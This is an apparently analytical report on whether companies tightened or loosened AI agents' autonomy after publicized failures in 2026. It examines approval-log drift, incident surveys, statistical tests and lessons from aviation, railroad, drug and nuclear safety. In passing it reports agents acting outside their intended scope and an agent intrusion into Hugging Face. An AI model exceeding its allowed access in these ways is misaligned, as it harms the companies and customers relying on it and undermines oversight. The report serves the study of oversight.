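| Where to look | Sign of drift | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The first written rule and the current one | The current rule allows far more, though no single change was large | Tests of the agents supported the changes |
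| Exceptions to the rule | Staff have renewed the same exception several times for the same reason | A fix is under way and a temporary control covers the gap |
| Closed incidents | Staff closed them before anyone had fixed the cause | Somebody showed that the problem was harmless |
| Approval logs | Reviewers approve faster and reject less each quarter | The agents make fewer mistakes |
| Reports to senior managers | Warnings from the team's report are missing from the summary | The team resolved them first |

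Approval logs are the hardest of these to interpret, because reviewers reject fewer changes both when they get careless and when the agents improve. The insurer can tell the two apart by planting errors in the approval queue. Suppose it plants 50 wrong changes each year, set up so that they can't reach live records. If reviewers caught 48 last year and catch 30 this year, they have probably stopped reading closely, and their low rejection rate is no longer evidence that the agents are doing well.

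An auditor should also ask the head of operations what result would make the company tighten its rule again. The answer might be two wrong payments in a quarter or one successful prompt injection. If the head of operations can't name a result, the rule can probably only get looser. Otherwise, the auditor can search the logs to see whether that result has already occurred.

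## Using surveys to tell whether companies changed

An auditor can tell whether one company changed by reading its logs, but researchers studying companies in general mostly rely on surveys, in which managers describe their own organizations. Many surveys in 2026 covered AI agents, but most measured how often agents had caused trouble or whether executives trusted them, not what agents could do without a person's approval. One survey came closer, with questions in June, July and August about unreviewed changes to live systems, and the answers shifted a lot over those months.

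### How many companies have had an incident of their own

Published figures range from 29% to 98%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) that 65% of organizations had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Token Security, which sells tools for managing the accounts that software and agents use, commissioned the survey.

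*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the same percentage for a different event. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders and found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the companies. Only 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact, and another 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Those two groups add up to about 65%, so more than half of the companies in the headline figure seem to have had only a near miss.

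The highest figure comes from an Economist Enterprise study supported by Rubrik, a data recovery company. Enterprise DNA, a training and consulting firm, reports that 98% of the study's 804 respondents said their organization had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident." All respondents worked at organizations with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

IBM counted incidents instead of companies. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports that the 2,000 technology executives in IBM's study had an average of 54 agent incidents each in the previous year. IBM defined an incident as any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. Of these, 17%, or about nine a year for each executive, took more than four hours to contain.

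The press covered two more surveys in the fall. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covered one by Dataiku, an AI software company. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) covered one by BSI, which writes standards and certifies companies that meet them.

| Sponsor | What counted | Result | Before the July 2026 disclosures? |
|---|---|---|---|
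| Token Security | Any agent-related incident in the past year | 65% | Yes, released on 20 April |
| IBM | Anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct | Average of 54 a year | Unclear, no field date |
| Cequence Security (EMA's survey) | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% | Unclear, published by 1 September |
| Cequence Security (EMA's survey) | The same, with measurable impact | 29% | Unclear, published by 1 September |
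| Rubrik | A "disruptive" agent-related incident | 98% | Unclear, no field date |
| Dataiku | An agent that went "rogue" and affected the business or its customers | Over half of UK firms | Unclear, reported on 27 September |
| BSI | An AI failure in the past year | 75% | No, an October study |

BSI's study is from October, but its question covers a full year, so most of the failures it counted probably happened before the July disclosures.

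### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the spread comes from the wording. Consider the insurer with 40 agents. During the year, its controls stopped 60 out-of-scope actions, its agents changed the wrong customer's record nine times, and it had no serious loss. Its answer would depend on the question:

| Question | Insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Has an agent acted outside its intended scope? | Yes, at least 60 times |
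| Has a person had to correct something an agent did? | Yes, at least nine times |
| Has an agent had a measurable impact on the organization? | Probably not |
| Has an agent caused a disruptive incident? | It depends who answers |

The head of operations might answer no to the last question, while the claims handler who spends every Monday morning correcting addresses might answer yes.

Company size matters too, because a company with more agents has more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose every agent everywhere has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a given year. The chance that a company has at least one is:

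1 − 0.98ⁿ, where *n* is the number of agents

That is about 55% for a company with 40 agents and 98% for a company with 200. The larger company's agents are no more dangerous, but a survey of companies its size would make agents look almost twice as risky as a survey of smaller ones would. A rate per agent or per run would avoid this problem.

IBM's average of 54 incidents per company doesn't mean that a typical company had 54, since a few companies with thousands of agents could account for most of the incidents. That average is compatible with the alliance's 65% if many companies had none.

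Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. A company that starts logging its agents properly may report more incidents the next year even if its agents behave better.

All the sponsors in the table sell something that a worried customer might buy. This probably influences what they ask and which number they put in the headline, though it doesn't mean they invented their results. Rubrik, for example, sells recovery tools, and the study it supported argues that companies spend too little on recovery. An EMA headline of "29% report measurable impact" would have been just as accurate as the one about 65%, but less useful to a security company.

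The 29% figure is probably the most useful for assessing a single company, because it excludes near misses and concerns an effect that somebody could check. But it comes from 202 people at companies that may have been unusually interested in agent security.

### What companies did after their own incidents

Companies do sometimes withdraw an agent that causes trouble. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey in which Sinch, which sells customer messaging services, questioned 2,527 senior decision makers in ten countries. Before the July disclosures, 74% of the companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data.

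In June, *AI Rollback* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI, reported a much lower number from a study by CambrianEdge.ai, in which 18% of organizations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A company that shut down one customer service agent and kept 30 others would count toward Sinch's 74%, but its managers might not say they had rolled back an AI initiative.

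In Sinch's survey, the rollback rate was higher, at 81%, among companies with the most mature governance. These companies may have more agents to roll back. They may also notice problems sooner or have someone with the authority to turn an agent off, in which case a rollback can be a sign that a control worked.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys companies about how they test AI agents. Its July report, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, found that companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed customers were moving toward agent autonomy faster than other companies, even though they trusted automated tests less. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) concluded that companies were responding to failures by reducing the number of people who could catch the next one.

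The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because it compared different companies at one time. A company that releases agents quickly has more failures and also more to gain from skipping reviews, so failures and skipped reviews would be correlated even if failures made every company more careful. VentureBeat's June results fit this explanation. Larger companies were slightly more likely than smaller ones to have had such a failure (54% against 48%) and to allow or plan releases without human review (70% against 64%). To learn how a failure changes a company, researchers would need to know how quickly it was releasing agents beforehand.

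### Fewer companies planned to let agents make unreviewed changes

The best survey evidence about the July 2026 disclosures comes from the same VentureBeat series. Respondents said whether their organization would let an agent change live software or systems after passing automated tests, without a person checking the change. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat) gives the June results, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares July with August. The July survey covered 108 companies, according to Renascence.

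| Measure | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan unreviewed changes, among companies with autonomous agents | 66–75% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval, among the same companies | 22–25% | 20% | 42% |
| Already allow some unreviewed changes, among all respondents | 34% | – | 27% |
| Plan to allow them within a year, among all respondents | 33% | – | 20% |
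| Expect human review to be the fastest-growing reliability investment | 26% | 31% | 30% |
| Expect automated testing to be the fastest-growing | 16% | 19% | 21% |

The June ranges are estimates because VentureBeat published that month's results for all respondents, including companies without autonomous agents. In June, 66% allowed or planned unreviewed changes, 22% ruled them out, and 12% gave another answer. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allowed or planned unreviewed changes was between 66%, if all of that 12% had agents, and 75% (66 ÷ 88), if none of them did.

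June and July therefore look similar, and the drop came in August. Between June and August, the share of all respondents planning to allow unreviewed changes fell by 13 percentage points. The share already allowing them fell by 7, which could easily be chance with samples this small. The survey is fairly good evidence that respondents in August were less willing to give agents new autonomy, but weak evidence that any company took autonomy away.

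This matters for judging how a company manages risk, because a company can drop a plan in August and return to it in January. An agent that was making unreviewed changes in June may well have still been making them in August.

Spending expectations barely changed between July and August. Human review was the most common choice for fastest-growing investment in both months, at 31% and then 30%. Respondents could choose only one area, so a company that expected to spend more on reviewers but even more on monitoring would not have chosen human review. The share could therefore stay flat even if more companies meant to keep people in the process for longer and budgeted for it. The answers also don't show how much any company spent.

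### How likely the drop is to be chance

A two-proportion test shows whether random sampling could easily produce a difference this large. It divides the difference by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary from sample to sample if nothing had changed:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and p is the share in both groups combined. In August, 16% of the 140 respondents had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. July had at most 108. Using those numbers:

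z = (0.75 − 0.56) ÷ √[0.65 × 0.35 × (1/108 + 1/118)] ≈ 3.0

If 16% of July's respondents also had no autonomous agents, July's base was about 91 and z is about 2.8. Either way, if the population had not changed, two random samples would show a difference this large less than once in 200 tries. The share of companies expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, which gives a z of about 3.4 to 3.6.

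Comparing all respondents in June and August is also a useful check, because both sample sizes are known and it doesn't require guessing how many of July's respondents had agents. The share that allowed or planned unreviewed changes fell from 66% of 157 respondents in June to 47% of 140 in August (z of about 3.3).

The size of the drop is much less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval for the drop from July to August runs from about 6 to 32 points. A drop of 6 points would be a minor adjustment, while 32 would mean nearly a third of these companies had changed their minds within weeks.

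### Why the test is weaker than it looks

These calculations assume random samples, but VentureBeat's respondents are readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each month. The news could have changed who answered, because someone who had just read about the Hugging Face intrusion and was worried about agents might be more interested in a survey on agent reliability.

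Suppose no company changed its plans at all. In July, 75% of potential respondents allow or plan unreviewed changes and 25% don't, and both groups are equally likely to answer. If the cautious group became 2.4 times as likely as the other to answer in August, the survey would show:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 2.4) ≈ 56%

That would reproduce the whole drop even if no company had changed. A ratio of 2.4 is large, and I doubt self-selection explains the whole drop. But a ratio of 1.5 would lower the share to 67%, which would account for a bit under half of it.

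Another result from the same survey suggests that the mix of respondents changed between July and August. The share using OpenAI's built-in testing tools rose from 31% to 59%. If every respondent answered that question, the change has a z of about 4.4, which makes it more statistically significant than the change in autonomy. It would be surprising if so many companies adopted the same tools within a month, especially in the month after OpenAI named its own models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion.

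Plumb checked one difference between the July and August respondents. The share with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% to 53%. Among these buyers, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. They were more permissive than respondents overall in both months, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure. Their larger share therefore can't explain the overall drop, but the respondents could have differed in other ways, such as their industry or how many agents they ran.

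VentureBeat acknowledged the sampling problem and called its June results a directional signal. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* (2026) also discloses that VentureBeat has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs a conference for companies that use AI. That interest doesn't obviously favor reporting a drop over a rise.

### What the timing can show about cause

The July survey may have overlapped with the disclosures, which Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic made between 16 and 30 July. Coverage of the survey gives only the month, so some people may have answered before any of the disclosures and others after most of them.

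The June survey avoids the problem because it came before all three disclosures, while the August survey came after them. The June and July results were similar, so the comparison works reasonably well even without July's exact dates. Respondents in August also couldn't have been reacting to the Medicare breach, which became public on 24 September. Plumb points out that the August survey also came before a widely read essay of 12 September in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI.

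The timing fits the idea that the July disclosures made companies more cautious, but it also fits other explanations. On 28 July, *EY Survey* (McWilliams, 2026) reported that most senior leaders surveyed by the accounting and consulting firm EY were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, the fees for the text that models process. A company that cut back its plans for agents to save money would give VentureBeat the same answer as one frightened by the news about Hugging Face.

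Companies may also have been reacting to their own failures. In August, 61% of respondents at organizations that tested agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed customers in the past year. The June figure was 50%, or about 54% after excluding organizations that ran no tests, and the 7-point rise from 54% is small enough to be chance. Such failures were common all summer, so they don't explain a sudden change very well, but some companies could have had more or worse failures in August.

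Some of the caution predated the disclosures. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), published on 2 July, reported that companies were using AI in more of their operations while trusting it less to act on its own. In its survey, 90% of retailers, 85% of construction firms and every wholesaler let agents look up information but not carry out actions. If companies were already growing wary in June, the August results might partly reflect that earlier trend.

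VentureBeat's readers also read an unusual amount about AI, so they would have seen far more about the July disclosures than the head of claims at an ordinary insurer. Even if the disclosures caused the whole drop among these respondents, the effect was probably smaller at companies whose managers don't follow technology news.

### Did companies use fewer agents?

A fall in the number of companies using agents would be the clearest sign of retreat, but adoption figures can fall for other reasons. In its quarterly survey of large US companies, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG found that 11% had deployed agents in the first quarter of 2025, 42% in the third and 26% in the fourth. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) says the share fell because leading companies were preparing larger systems and had adopted stricter definitions of an agent, not because companies were pulling back.

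KPMG advises companies on AI, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, but the point about definitions is good. A company that called its customer service chatbot an agent in September might have stopped by December without changing the software. If both quarters had 130 respondents, the number KPMG gives for its survey, the drop from 42% to 26% has a z-score of about 2.7, which is nearly as strong as VentureBeat's result. Even so, the drop may reflect a change in vocabulary.

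The US Census Bureau's data are less likely to be skewed by enthusiasm for a particular product, because the bureau surveys businesses of all kinds. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the bureau's figures showed AI use starting to decline among large firms. Companies were then questioning whether their AI projects paid off, and the Hugging Face disclosure was still ten months away. The figures also cover AI in general, so a company that shut down all its agents but kept its chatbots would still count as an AI user.

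The executives in IBM's study, however, expected to have 38% more agents by 2027. At the same time, EMA's respondents reported that 30% of their agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or ended, and that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or roughly 15% of all pilots.

Stopping a pilot is one of the more convincing signs that a company has changed how it manages risk. But Mascellino also reports that many companies did not clean up after their pilots, even though the agents had credentials and access to live systems. Such a company no longer benefits from the agent but still carries some of its risk. An auditor should ask for proof that somebody revoked the credentials.

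None of these figures shows a fall in agent use after July 2026. They show that adoption was already rising and falling for other reasons, so even a clear fall that autumn would be hard to attribute to the disclosures.

### Did companies give agents less autonomy?

A company can reduce its risk without removing any agents by requiring approval for more actions. Apart from VentureBeat's, most surveys on this subject describe a single point in time, and they can seem to contradict one another.

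In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in a study sponsored by the software company Workato and Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) describes a study, led by Melissa Pan, of over 300 teams with agents in live use. It found that 68% of agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. This figure makes a good baseline because companies can count steps in their logs.

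A year later, the consulting firm Avanade published results that sound far more permissive. The research firm Vanson Bourne had surveyed 3,600 decision makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026). For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval.

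The two surveys don't show that companies loosened their controls in the time between them. Avanade asked about chatbots, prediction software and process automation as well as newer agents. A retailer whose chatbot answers thousands of customers without review, but can only look up their orders, would count as cautious in PYMNTS's survey and permissive in Avanade's.

How much people trust agents is a poor guide to what their companies permit agents to do. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey, commissioned by the software company SAS, of 2,700 decision makers in 28 countries. Nearly 90% said that agents had some decision-making role in their organization, but only 66% trusted them. So at least a fifth of respondents didn't trust agents but worked at organizations that gave agents such a role.

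This could be worrying, or those organizations might check their agents' decisions carefully because they don't trust them. Semafor also describes confidence as falling as AI gains autonomy, but it compares trust in agents with trust in generative AI more broadly, which was about 75%. Both figures come from the same survey, so they don't show that anyone lost trust over time.

The Cloud Security Alliance's April survey included a more useful question. It found that 53% of organizations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required human review for riskier ones, while 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Asking the same organizations again, and also asking for examples of low-risk and high-risk tasks, would show whether the boundary between the two had moved. Without examples, an organization could reclassify payments under $5,000 as low-risk and still give the same answer.

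### Did controls get better?

Executives say they care about controls. In Avanade's survey, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Security, privacy and compliance was also the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%. But 87% said AI projects needed faster authorization, and most of them also wanted approval and monitoring to be more effective. A company can want both, but it still has to decide how long a review may take.

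Two EY surveys suggest a similar change in priorities, but they don't measure one because they asked different groups of executives. In mid-September, EY (2026) reported that companies were deploying autonomous systems faster than they were improving their processes and controls. In December, EY (2026) reported that senior leaders were willing to accept higher overhead and slower rollouts to protect their data and govern autonomous systems. Being willing to accept a slower rollout is also easier than slowing one down.

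EMA's survey shows that executives' confidence can be far from their companies' practice. In the survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least privilege, the minimum access required for the task. At least 61% of respondents were therefore confident without it. EMA's Christopher Steffen said the gap is between what companies write down and what they enforce.

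Respondents were also slow to contain problems. Only 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent working as fast as the ones that broke into Hugging Face could take more than 600 actions in four hours. In Rubrik's study, only 30% of organizations had strong, tested ways to undo an agent's harmful actions.

Most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if costs exceeded approved limits, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). A security team could probably cut off a dangerous agent faster than that, but an insurer that has never tried to stop all 12 of its agents with write access doesn't know how long it would take.

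These surveys found weak controls in 2026, but they can't show whether controls were improving. That year, 32.2% of companies could contain an agent within minutes, which would be good progress if the figure had been 20% in 2025 but a decline if it had been 40%. To measure the change, the researchers would have to ask the same question again.

IBM's study is one of the few that connects controls with results. Organizations that built controls directly into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, and ran 16 times as many agents. If both figures are totals per organization, the incident rate per agent was only about a twentieth as high:

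0.75 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.047

Controls might explain part of that difference, but one this large probably has other causes too. An organization with thousands of agents may use most of them for simple, repetitive tasks, while one with a few dozen may use them for harder work. IBM also sells software for governing AI, and buying such software probably would not reduce a company's incidents per agent by 95%.

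### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether publicized failures change companies, researchers would have to follow the same companies over time and look at their systems instead of asking their executives. For example, 200 companies could share a monthly export of their agents' permissions and approval settings. The exports would have to start before the next big incident, whose timing is unknown, and continue for at least a year afterward. A cyber insurer or a company that manages access for many clients could run such a study, because it may already have some of the data.

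Surveying the same companies each month would remove the problem of different people answering each time. It would also show how many companies became stricter and how many became looser, which a net change hides. A 19-point drop among 100 companies could mean that 19 became stricter and the rest stayed the same, or that 35 became stricter and 16 became looser. The second case would be much more worrying for anyone who insures those 16.

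Researchers should count runs as well as agents. Suppose the insurer removes write access from four of its 12 agents, but those four account for only 2,000 of the 180,000 runs a year. The number of agents with write access falls by a third, but the number of runs that could change a live record falls by only about 1%.

A before-and-after comparison still can't separate the incident from everything else that happened that month. Rising token costs, for instance, could make companies cut back on agents generally. One solution is to compare a permission closely related to the incident with one that isn't. After a widely reported database deletion, the results might look like this:

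| Runs that could do this without approval | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete live data | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Email customers | 40% | 36% | −4 points |

Costs and other general pressures should affect both permissions, so the researchers would subtract one change from the other and estimate that the incident reduced unapproved deletion by 8 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two permissions would have changed by the same amount without the incident. The researchers could check whether they usually did so using several months of data from before the incident. The method could also underestimate the effect if the incident led companies to tighten all permissions, including those for email.

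An experiment could test more firmly a narrower question, whether a detailed briefing about an incident leads companies to tighten their agents' permissions. After an incident, the insurer's own cyber insurer could send the briefing to a random half of its clients and to the rest three months later. Urgent warnings would have to go to everyone at once. If 10% of clients would tighten permissions anyway and the briefing raised that to 25%, a study with about 100 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

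The experiment would measure the effect of the briefing, since both groups would have seen the same headlines. For an insurer or regulator deciding what to do after the next incident, that may be more useful than knowing the effect of the headlines, because they can send a briefing but can't control the news.

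## Comparing with accidents in other industries

Nobody has yet tracked whether companies change their AI agents' permissions after a publicized failure, but researchers have spent decades studying what organizations do after rockets explode, trains crash and drugs harm patients. Some of those organizations changed a great deal, and these cases give a better idea of when a failure leads to change. However, a statistical method common in this research can make random numbers look like evidence of learning.

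### Learning from one's own failures

In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA hardly investigated, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In January 2003, insulation broke off Columbia, and NASA lost the shuttle and its crew of seven. The agency suspended flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes.

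Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 study covered more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. As strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports, organizations that had already had a failed launch were less likely to have another failure than organizations with none were to have their first. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, after three years they would keep about 70% of what they had learned from failures (0.89³) and 4% of what they had learned from successes (0.34³).

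Those results may be too encouraging. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that predict the next outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. If launches are grouped by the number of failures before them, each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because the launch after a failure belongs to the next group. The failure in each group always has the most successes before it, so the calculation makes past successes look harmful and past failures look helpful, even if every launch is a coin toss. When the method's critics ran it on random data with no learning, they often found strong, statistically significant learning effects.

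The same method was then applied to 23 years of US liver transplants, with a patient's death within a day counted as a failure. Hospitals seemed to learn from these deaths, but the apparent effect was about half as large as the one in random data. A simpler test, which looked only at a center's previous transplant, found no learning. After a patient died within a day, the center's next patient was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day. The average risk was about 1.1%.

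That result doesn't prove that hospitals fail to learn. The critics looked back over at most ten transplants, or about three months at the average center, and a hospital may need longer to investigate a death and change its procedures. The critics also say that the launch study and others like it differ from the standard method in ways that may reduce the problem. But the 89% figure is a weak basis for assuming a company will remember an agent failure for years.

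Blame is one reason an organization might not learn from its failures. The critics quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures were truly somebody's fault. They usually said 2% to 5%, but they also said their organizations treated 70% to 90% of failures as somebody's fault. A claims handler who expects to be blamed for an agent's mistake has a good reason to fix it without reporting it.

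### Why a mix of causes taught airlines more

Airlines have unusually good accident data. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used US airlines' records from 1983 to 1997 to ask whether some failures teach more than others. They measured accidents and less serious incidents per 100,000 departures, and scored how varied the causes of an airline's recent events had been:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

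Here pᵢ is the share of causes of type *i*, such as pilot error or bad weather. If an airline's only accident had a single cause, its score is 0. If the accident had four different causes, the score is −4 × (¼ × ln ¼), or about 1.39.

Airlines whose earlier events had more varied causes had fewer events later. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures, and the table shows how much lower the rate was for an airline one standard deviation above average on each measure.

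| Measure of the airline's past three years | Fewer events per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|
| Number of events | 0.2 |
| Variety of causes within each event | 0.9 |
| Variety of causes across all its events | 1.7 |

An executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan the example of an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. If both had been pilot errors, the airline might have just blamed the pilots. Because the accidents looked so different, it investigated further and found that its emphasis on punctual departures had encouraged both the pilot and the mechanics to hurry.

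The insurer with 40 agents could compare its own incidents in the same way. If one agent overwrote an address and another sent a letter to the wrong customer, the two teams might each rewrite their own agent's instructions. But a joint review could find that both agents match customers by name instead of policy number.

In the airline results, it's hard to separate the effect of having more kinds of causes from the effect of having more events, because airlines with more events also tend to have more kinds of causes (the correlation was 0.82). But Haunschild and Sullivan used a rolling three-year record instead of a lifetime total, which should avoid part of the problem with the launch study.

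They also found that after accidents with a single cause, airlines had fewer single-cause accidents of the same type, but no fewer complicated ones. Replit's separation of databases would roughly fit this pattern if it stopped agents from deleting live data by mistake but did nothing about other failures.

### When other companies' failures help

Investigators of the 2000 Concorde crash found that Air France had not made changes to the plane's water deflector that British Airways had recommended in 1995. Both airlines flew the same unusual aircraft, so Air France had little reason to dismiss the advice as irrelevant.

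Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's study of near misses found that airlines learn from one another on average, but some learn more than others. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, airlines that flew many types of plane improved as the industry's total experience grew, while those with one or two types learned more from their own varied accidents. Larger, more complex airlines may have staff who analyze industry data. However, Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by total miles flown, so their measure also reflects better technology and stricter regulation.

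Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, examined the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far above or below its target, it learned more from other railroads' experience and less from its own. A railroad close to its target relied mostly on what it already knew. By the same logic, an insurer whose AI agents are meeting their error targets may be the least likely to study another company's failure.

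In *My Accident or Yours?* (2025), Dahlin and Baum returned to the same industry and period and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, but mainly through outsiders. Either an agency investigated an accident and recommended changes, or it studied accidents across the whole system and regulators acted on the pattern. Dahlin and Baum concluded that learning from failures is too important to leave to organizations alone.

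This is probably the most important result for companies reading about AI agents. A railroad that copied a competitor's response had to guess whether it addressed the real cause, while an investigator could tell the railroad which part had failed and what to do about it.

*Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) found that US commercial banks learned more from the troubles of local banks and thrifts (savings institutions) than from those of distant ones, judging by whether the banks survived. They also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their outright failures.

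The last finding may be consistent with the experiments in which near misses reassured people, because almost collapsing is usually frightening and expensive for a bank, and its competitors are unlikely to mistake that for a success. They can also learn what saved a bank that recovered, rather than only what went wrong at one that failed. Hugging Face may be useful in this way, since it detected an intruder, survived and published an account of what it did.

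Detailed disclosure can change companies' decisions even when nobody orders them to act on it. A 2007 US law required drug companies to publish detailed results of their clinical trials. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that drug companies then suspended more ongoing projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they learned from competitors' failures. To separate the law's effect from other changes at the time, the study used differences in how much information had been available before the law.

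Suspending a project does change a drug company's approach to risk, but it also saves money, and Hsu and colleagues found a stronger effect where money was tight. A company short of money might well react to bad news about agents by cancelling a pilot and refusing to pay for reviewers.

### Drug makers that became careful and then stopped

A company that responds strongly to a failure may later return to its old practices. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug makers.

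According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies studied had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Such an error could lead to a company withdrawing a drug, regulators refusing to approve one, or a prominent new warning on the label. Companies that had an error then applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers interpreted these changes as a shift from innovation to safety, which weakened over time.

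Staff who remember an error leave, new executives arrive with other plans, and investors get impatient. A long period without errors also makes people complacent. Polidoro said that no company in the sample managed to focus sharply on safety and on other goals at the same time.

Patents and trial articles are indirect measures. A serious error can leave a company with less money for inventing drugs, whatever its managers think about safety. Extra testing may also decline because the company has answered the question that prompted it. The research shows that companies' activity changed and then changed back, but not that their drugs became safer and then more dangerous.

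The insurer could easily copy this method by counting the new agents it launches each quarter and the hours its staff spend testing controls. If testing doubles after an incident and falls back within a year while launches speed up, the insurer is doing what the drug makers did. It would then need to show that the earlier tests had resolved a question about its controls.

### How nuclear operators and chemical makers policed themselves

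After disasters, two American industries set up programs to improve their own members, but only one of the programs had much power over those members.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Executives from two of them, Duke Power and the Salt River Project, led the committee that guided its creation, according to a National Academies publication. INPO inspects plants with teams that include people who run other plants. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the evaluations as intrusive and aimed at excellence rather than just compliance with regulations.

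INPO also embarrasses executives in front of one another. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that chief executives meet in a closed session at INPO's yearly conference and see the plants ranked from best to worst. A last-place ranking is much harder for a chief executive to ignore than a report from a safety department, because the other chief executives have seen it too.

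Those colleagues have a strong reason to care. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the transformation of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and the surprising success of the industry's self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' sense that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. A US law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes them share the cost of a major accident. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make a voluntary program nearly compulsory.

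Not everyone agreed that the nuclear industry had been transformed. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own data to argue that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. This suggests that peer pressure left some serious problems unsolved, though it doesn't show that INPO's inspections failed, because the report mainly criticized the government regulator.

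The chemical industry's turning point came in December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The industry's main US trade association later started Responsible Care, a program of codes for its members' safety and environmental practices. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted such codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. A code can improve an industry's reputation whether or not companies change anything at their plants.

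*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the environmental performance of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with that of other chemical companies. It tested two theories. One was that companies would adopt the program's standards because their peers had, and the other was that some members would take advantage of the program if there were no explicit penalties. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and the results favored the second theory.

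*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains three ways this can happen. A company that pollutes heavily has the most to gain from a respectable label, so it may be keener to join (adverse selection). After joining, a company may do less than it promised because nobody can see what it does (moral hazard). A company can also stay outside and benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified similar problems with Responsible Care.

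| | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked members' work | Inspection teams that included staff from other plants | Mostly the members themselves |
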